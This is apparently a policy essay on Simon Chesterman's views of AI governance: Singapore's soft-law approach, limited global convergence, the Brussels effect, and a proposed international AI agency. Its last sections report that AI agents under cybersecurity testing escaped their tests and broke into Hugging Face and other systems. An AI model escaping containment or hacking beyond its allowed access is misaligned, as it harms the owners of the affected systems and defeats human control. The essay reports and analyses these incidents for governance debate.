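Acting as a broker also requires rivals who want one. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reports that Singapore's leaders know they must show both great powers what they have to offer, and that their old approach may no longer work. "Rule-taker" is accurate for chips and frontier models, but it understates Singapore's work on testing and largely leaves out its power to regulate the use of AI at home.

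### Is the voluntary approach too weak?

Singapore MPs have pressed the government on when guidance will become law. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI replied on 6 May that it would monitor deployments, consult and adjust the framework, but did not say what would trigger that change. In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked what risk thresholds would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI listed the factors it considers but gave no threshold and did not commit to requiring oversight.

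The missing trigger is a problem on Chesterman's own terms. If inactivity is meant to give a government time to develop a strategy, the government needs some idea of when that time should end. Singapore published its first framework in 2019 and has since built tests and expertise, so it has not been passive. Still, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a government is waiting for better evidence or prefers not to regulate. When an MP asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks after the Grok affair, MDDI replied on 25 February 2026 that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

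A response in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, questions the motive for Singapore's light-touch regulation. Officials present the approach as flexibility, but the response describes it as a political and economic settlement that helps capital and technology flow through the country. Chesterman gave much the same account of the policy's purpose in 2021, without treating it as a criticism.

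Trajano (2025), writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, argues that ASEAN countries now need more binding rules because risks are growing, and that Singapore could serve as a benchmark. Defenders of soft law in the region usually argue that binding rules fail where governments cannot enforce them. That concern is fair for ASEAN's poorer members but hardly applies to Singapore, which has capable regulators and already enforces demanding laws on finance and online content.

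The criticism is weaker where general law already applies. A scammer who uses AI is still breaking the law, and the Workplace Fairness Act still binds an employer who uses software to choose staff. The criticism is stronger for autonomous agents, which can cause harm that nobody specifically intended. In October 2026, months after an AI agent hacked an Australian government system, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was considering further safeguards.

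The digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already compared AI with civil aviation in September. According to AsiaOne, she pointed to the hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations that keep passengers safe and said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. Airlines cannot opt out of licences and inspections, so the comparison suggests binding law. However, Teo also said the safeguards needed more research and testing.

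Chesterman's other work gives the critics some support. In the essay where he calls soft norms rational for small states, he also writes that industry self-restraint will not preserve prohibitions on the most dangerous uses. In July 2026, he and Wendy Hall said that voluntary commitments could not replace public authority. These positions are compatible if small states use soft norms for ordinary risks and binding law for serious ones, but Singapore's rules for AI agents are still almost entirely soft norms.

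## Does he expect the world's AI rules to converge?

Chesterman expects the world's AI rules to converge only in part. He thinks governments already share a set of principles for AI, but that their laws will continue to differ and that they will build little at the global level until a crisis forces them to. In his Just Security essay, he allows that they could act sooner if the incentives holding them back changed. He gives no dates or probabilities.

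### Shared principles, different laws

In his 2023 working paper, Chesterman found variations on six themes in nearly all the AI guidelines written since 2018. The guidelines he cites come from companies, governments and international bodies, and include Chinese as well as Western documents. He also asked whether the principles add anything to the law most countries already have.

| Theme | What the guidelines ask | What it adds to existing law, in his view |
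|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI should increase human potential and stay under human control | Possibly new limits on what developers may build |
| Transparency | People should be able to understand a system and explain its decisions | Possibly new limits on opaque systems |
| Safety | Systems should work as intended and resist hacking | Little beyond product liability and reasonable cybersecurity |
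| Accountability | Victims should have a remedy when harm results | Little |
| Non-discrimination | Systems should be inclusive and avoid impermissible bias | Little |
| Privacy | Developers and users should protect personal data | Little |

He told APIEx in August 2025 that the list still held, though sustainability had become more prominent as people noticed how much energy AI uses.

Such agreement requires little of a government, since four of the six principles mostly amount to obeying existing laws. It also does not settle the hard questions. For example, two governments can both endorse human control and still disagree about whether the police may use live facial recognition.

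Chesterman therefore expects laws to vary. He ended the 2023 paper with a joke about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, saying the only safe bet was that there would be more than three. He doesn't want uniform laws either. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) calls comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable" because national legislatures, agencies and courts can deal with most uses. He worries about variation where harm crosses borders, since a dangerous system can operate from whichever country has the weakest rules.

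His later forecasts are hardly more precise. In the 2025 interview he said that a regime without China would mean accepting a split into at least two systems, which he thought possible but undesirable. In July 2026 Chesterman and Hall wrote that the EU, the United States, China, Britain and Singapore were each moving in different directions, and that many other states would import rules and tools designed elsewhere. This is the closest he comes to a prediction, and it implies more convergence than he acknowledges. If most states import their rules from a few suppliers, their laws will fall into a few similar groups. He does not say which supplier he expects them to choose.

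### The Brussels effect

Many Europeans hoped the EU would supply the world's AI rules. The "Brussels effect", a term Bradford coined in 2012, is the spread of EU rules to other countries. A company that must meet a strict European rule may apply it everywhere, because separate versions of a product cost more. Foreign governments may also find it easier to copy the rule into their own law. The GDPR spread in both ways.

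In the 2023 paper, Chesterman says that "optimists" hope the AI Act will repeat this success. The word suggests that he is not one of them, though he does not argue against the idea.

His caution looks justified so far. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) found in March that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many likely imitators had given up on hard regulation, turned to other regional bodies or sought closer ties with Washington or Beijing. They explain that investment attracts governments more than comprehensive policy does, and Europe has few leading AI companies to offer.

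The EU then weakened its own example by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. No foreign government can yet see how those duties work in practice, and one that had copied the original timetable could now have stricter rules in force than the EU. A year earlier, Chesterman had told APIEx that several countries seemed to feel "buyer's remorse" over strict regulation.

The comparison with data protection may also have been too hopeful from the start. Governments had a concrete reason to imitate the GDPR, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the Commission judges adequate. They would get no similar benefit from imitating the AI Act.

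South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does for high-risk ones, but the Act has no list of banned uses. The effect may also be stronger among companies than among governments. Chatham House reports that most major developers have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though it considers the code contested and vulnerable to political pressure. A developer that has written safety documents for the EU can reuse them elsewhere with little extra work, so some European practice could spread without other countries writing it into law.

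### Leverage without interest

Chesterman attributes the lack of common rules to what he calls the tragedy of AI governance. Those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

Companies have the most direct control over AI, because they decide what to build and release, but restraint would reduce their profits. Scientists restrained themselves in 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing and put off the most dangerous experiments. Chesterman points out that almost all of them worked for public institutions and that one conference could hold most of the leading researchers. AI developers are too numerous and too competitive for a similar agreement to work.

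Large states can regulate AI, but they fear losing ground to one another. On treaties, Chatham House adds that the United States sees no need to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. The argument that states with more leverage are less willing to regulate works less well for domestic law. Chesterman acknowledges that the EU and China both had leverage and used it, so the pattern is a tendency with large exceptions.

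Chesterman calls small states rule-takers because they have an interest in protection but little influence over AI developers. Many are also absent from the negotiations. He cites the UN advisory body's finding that seven countries were party to all the prominent AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred were party to none. The seven are the members of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, so even China was missing from some of the initiatives. The sample excluded the UN's own initiatives, so the finding is better evidence of how few states belong to the smaller groups than of who takes part in AI diplomacy as a whole.

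In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman writes that users have an interest in safer AI but no leverage, because losing a single customer makes no difference to a large company. Organised users might do better, and he says privacy campaigns have shifted markets at least modestly. Organised workers also had some success in 2023, when Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly to keep studios from replacing them with AI. However, he thinks workers rarely have such power in the United States.

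### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

In 2021 Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to coordinate states that would not act alone. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. After the Soviet Union rejected an earlier American plan to put all atomic power under international control, President Eisenhower proposed helping states with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons with it.

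Chesterman wanted a similar bargain for AI. Most states would gain access to the technology's benefits and agree not to weaponise it. The leading powers would accept limits because their advantage in autonomous weapons will not last, and a world in which everyone has such weapons would be unstable. Global action works best, he argues, when the goal is narrow and shared, as it was when governments saved the ozone layer. So he kept the agency's red lines few:

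- No lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control".
- No AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable.
- No AI systems that investigators cannot trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer.

The third rule resembles the requirement that aircraft carry transponders. The agency would also set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate emergency responses. It would rely on member states for enforcement, with the UN Security Council as a last resort.

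Chesterman concedes that nuclear energy involves specific materials found in only some places, while "AI" is a vague term for software with countless uses. He also concedes that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither, and that tracing a rogue system to its maker may prove impossible. In the Just Security essay, he added that the greatest problem might be that international organisations rarely give companies a seat, although companies dominate the field. The bargain has another weakness, which he does not discuss. Developers already let anyone download many capable models, so a state can get much of the benefit without promising anything in return.

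By May 2025 he saw no political appetite for anything so elaborate. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office. But in February 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to an article on Just Security. In July Altman proposed a forum led by the United States, and Chesterman and Hall objected that it left out the UN.

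Their own proposal is more modest than the agency proposed in 2021. The new body would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model, and the article does not mention red lines. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States or China.

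This is a change of position. In 2021 Chesterman criticised less ambitious schemes for lacking both enforceable norms and universal reach, and he warned that a partnership designed to exclude China could help split AI governance in two. As recently as August 2025 he told APIEx that any regime needed to be truly global. In the same interview he said that a small group of countries can agree to deep commitments, while a large group can agree only to shallow ones. The new agency would begin with few members and shallow commitments, so at first it would have neither advantage. The case for it depends on its membership and duties growing, and on the judgement that waiting for unanimity would produce nothing.

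### Rival powers and regional bodies in 2026

Some cooperation between the United States and China seemed possible in May, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to China's foreign ministry. The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026) reported the agreement, but its main news was that Trump had postponed an order on the voluntary review of new models because he feared it would endanger the American lead. His reasoning fits Chesterman's remarks about an arms race. The order came only in June.

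The Star also describes some convergence. China's cabinet planned to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, which would bring China closer to the EU in form, although its legislature had already listed such a law for review three years running. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thought Washington and Beijing were both coming to accept that the most advanced models are not ordinary consumer software. The EU is also relaxing its timetable, so the three powers are in some respects closer than Chesterman and Hall's phrase "different directions" implies.

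The diplomacy looked worse by autumn. Hendrix (2026) reported in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in late September. On 28 September, Bremmer (2026) wrote in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* that the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation. An agreement to talk is a small exception to Chesterman's claim that little will happen before a crisis.

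A more serious challenge comes from researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, who analysed 1,041 policy documents that nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union, produced over a decade. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports that the researchers expected fragmentation but found that the bodies had converged on what governance should achieve, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, though they disagreed about methods.

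His main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses officials' authority over decisions that AI supports, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine, contest and correct a decision. He argues that governments can cooperate by recognising one another's methods, without a single rulebook or a central authority.

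The findings fit Chesterman's first two expectations well, since he also sees shared principles and differing rules. They are weaker evidence of a lasting new order. Turbov considers the convergence durable because separate institutions reached it independently, but many of the same governments sit in several of these bodies, and he notes that the G20 endorsed principles written by the OECD. He also writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure, although its guide to AI governance is voluntary. Documents show governments' stated aims, and equivalent aims may still produce very different levels of protection.

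Chesterman and Turbov disagree most about institutions. Turbov thinks a network of forums is more resilient than one agency, because the other forums can carry on when one is blocked. His argument is persuasive for health, education or climate projects, where states gain from cooperating even if some stay out. It is much less persuasive for Chesterman's red lines, because a single state that tolerates uncontainable AI could endanger all the others.

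### Was July 2026 the crisis?

Chesterman bases his crisis thesis on the history of international institutions. Governments negotiated the UN Charter during the Second World War, and founded the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in recent memory. In 2021, 2023 and 2025 he wrote that AI had produced no comparably "visceral" evidence of its destructive power. In 2021 he concluded that after a first AI emergency governments would have to build institutions in a hurry to prevent a second. By 2025 he feared that those institutions might come too late to prevent even a second emergency.

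In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in closely matches some descriptions of an AI crisis. Chatham House had listed failures that reveal a gap between assumed and actual human control, and Chesterman and Hall put a cyberattack first among their examples. Their article, published on 6 July, does not mention the break-in, but they write that AI's risks "are no longer speculative", which goes further than Chesterman's earlier work. It is unclear whether he has since called the break-in the crisis he had in mind.

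By the standard of his earlier writing, it probably was not. An attack on a software platform alarmed specialists, but it had far less emotional force than the destruction of a city, and it has changed international politics very little. In September, Koh and Walton argued for urgent international legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026). But in November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026).

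Official responses have shown the kind of variation Chesterman expects, coming mostly from authorities using their own law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in "California sues OpenAI..." (November 2026). The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on the 4th, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption may protect such testing, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). A draft bill in Congress would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, but it has not passed.

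The thesis that institutions follow crises is hard to test, because it can never be wrong if only events that produce new institutions count as crises. The Chernobyl disaster, which Chesterman discusses in 2021, is a fairer benchmark. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by 26 September states had concluded two treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. Roughly five months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in without a comparable agreement. But governments in 1986 already had the IAEA, with its staff and expertise. The lack of such a body for AI strengthens Chesterman and Hall's case for founding one before the next emergency.
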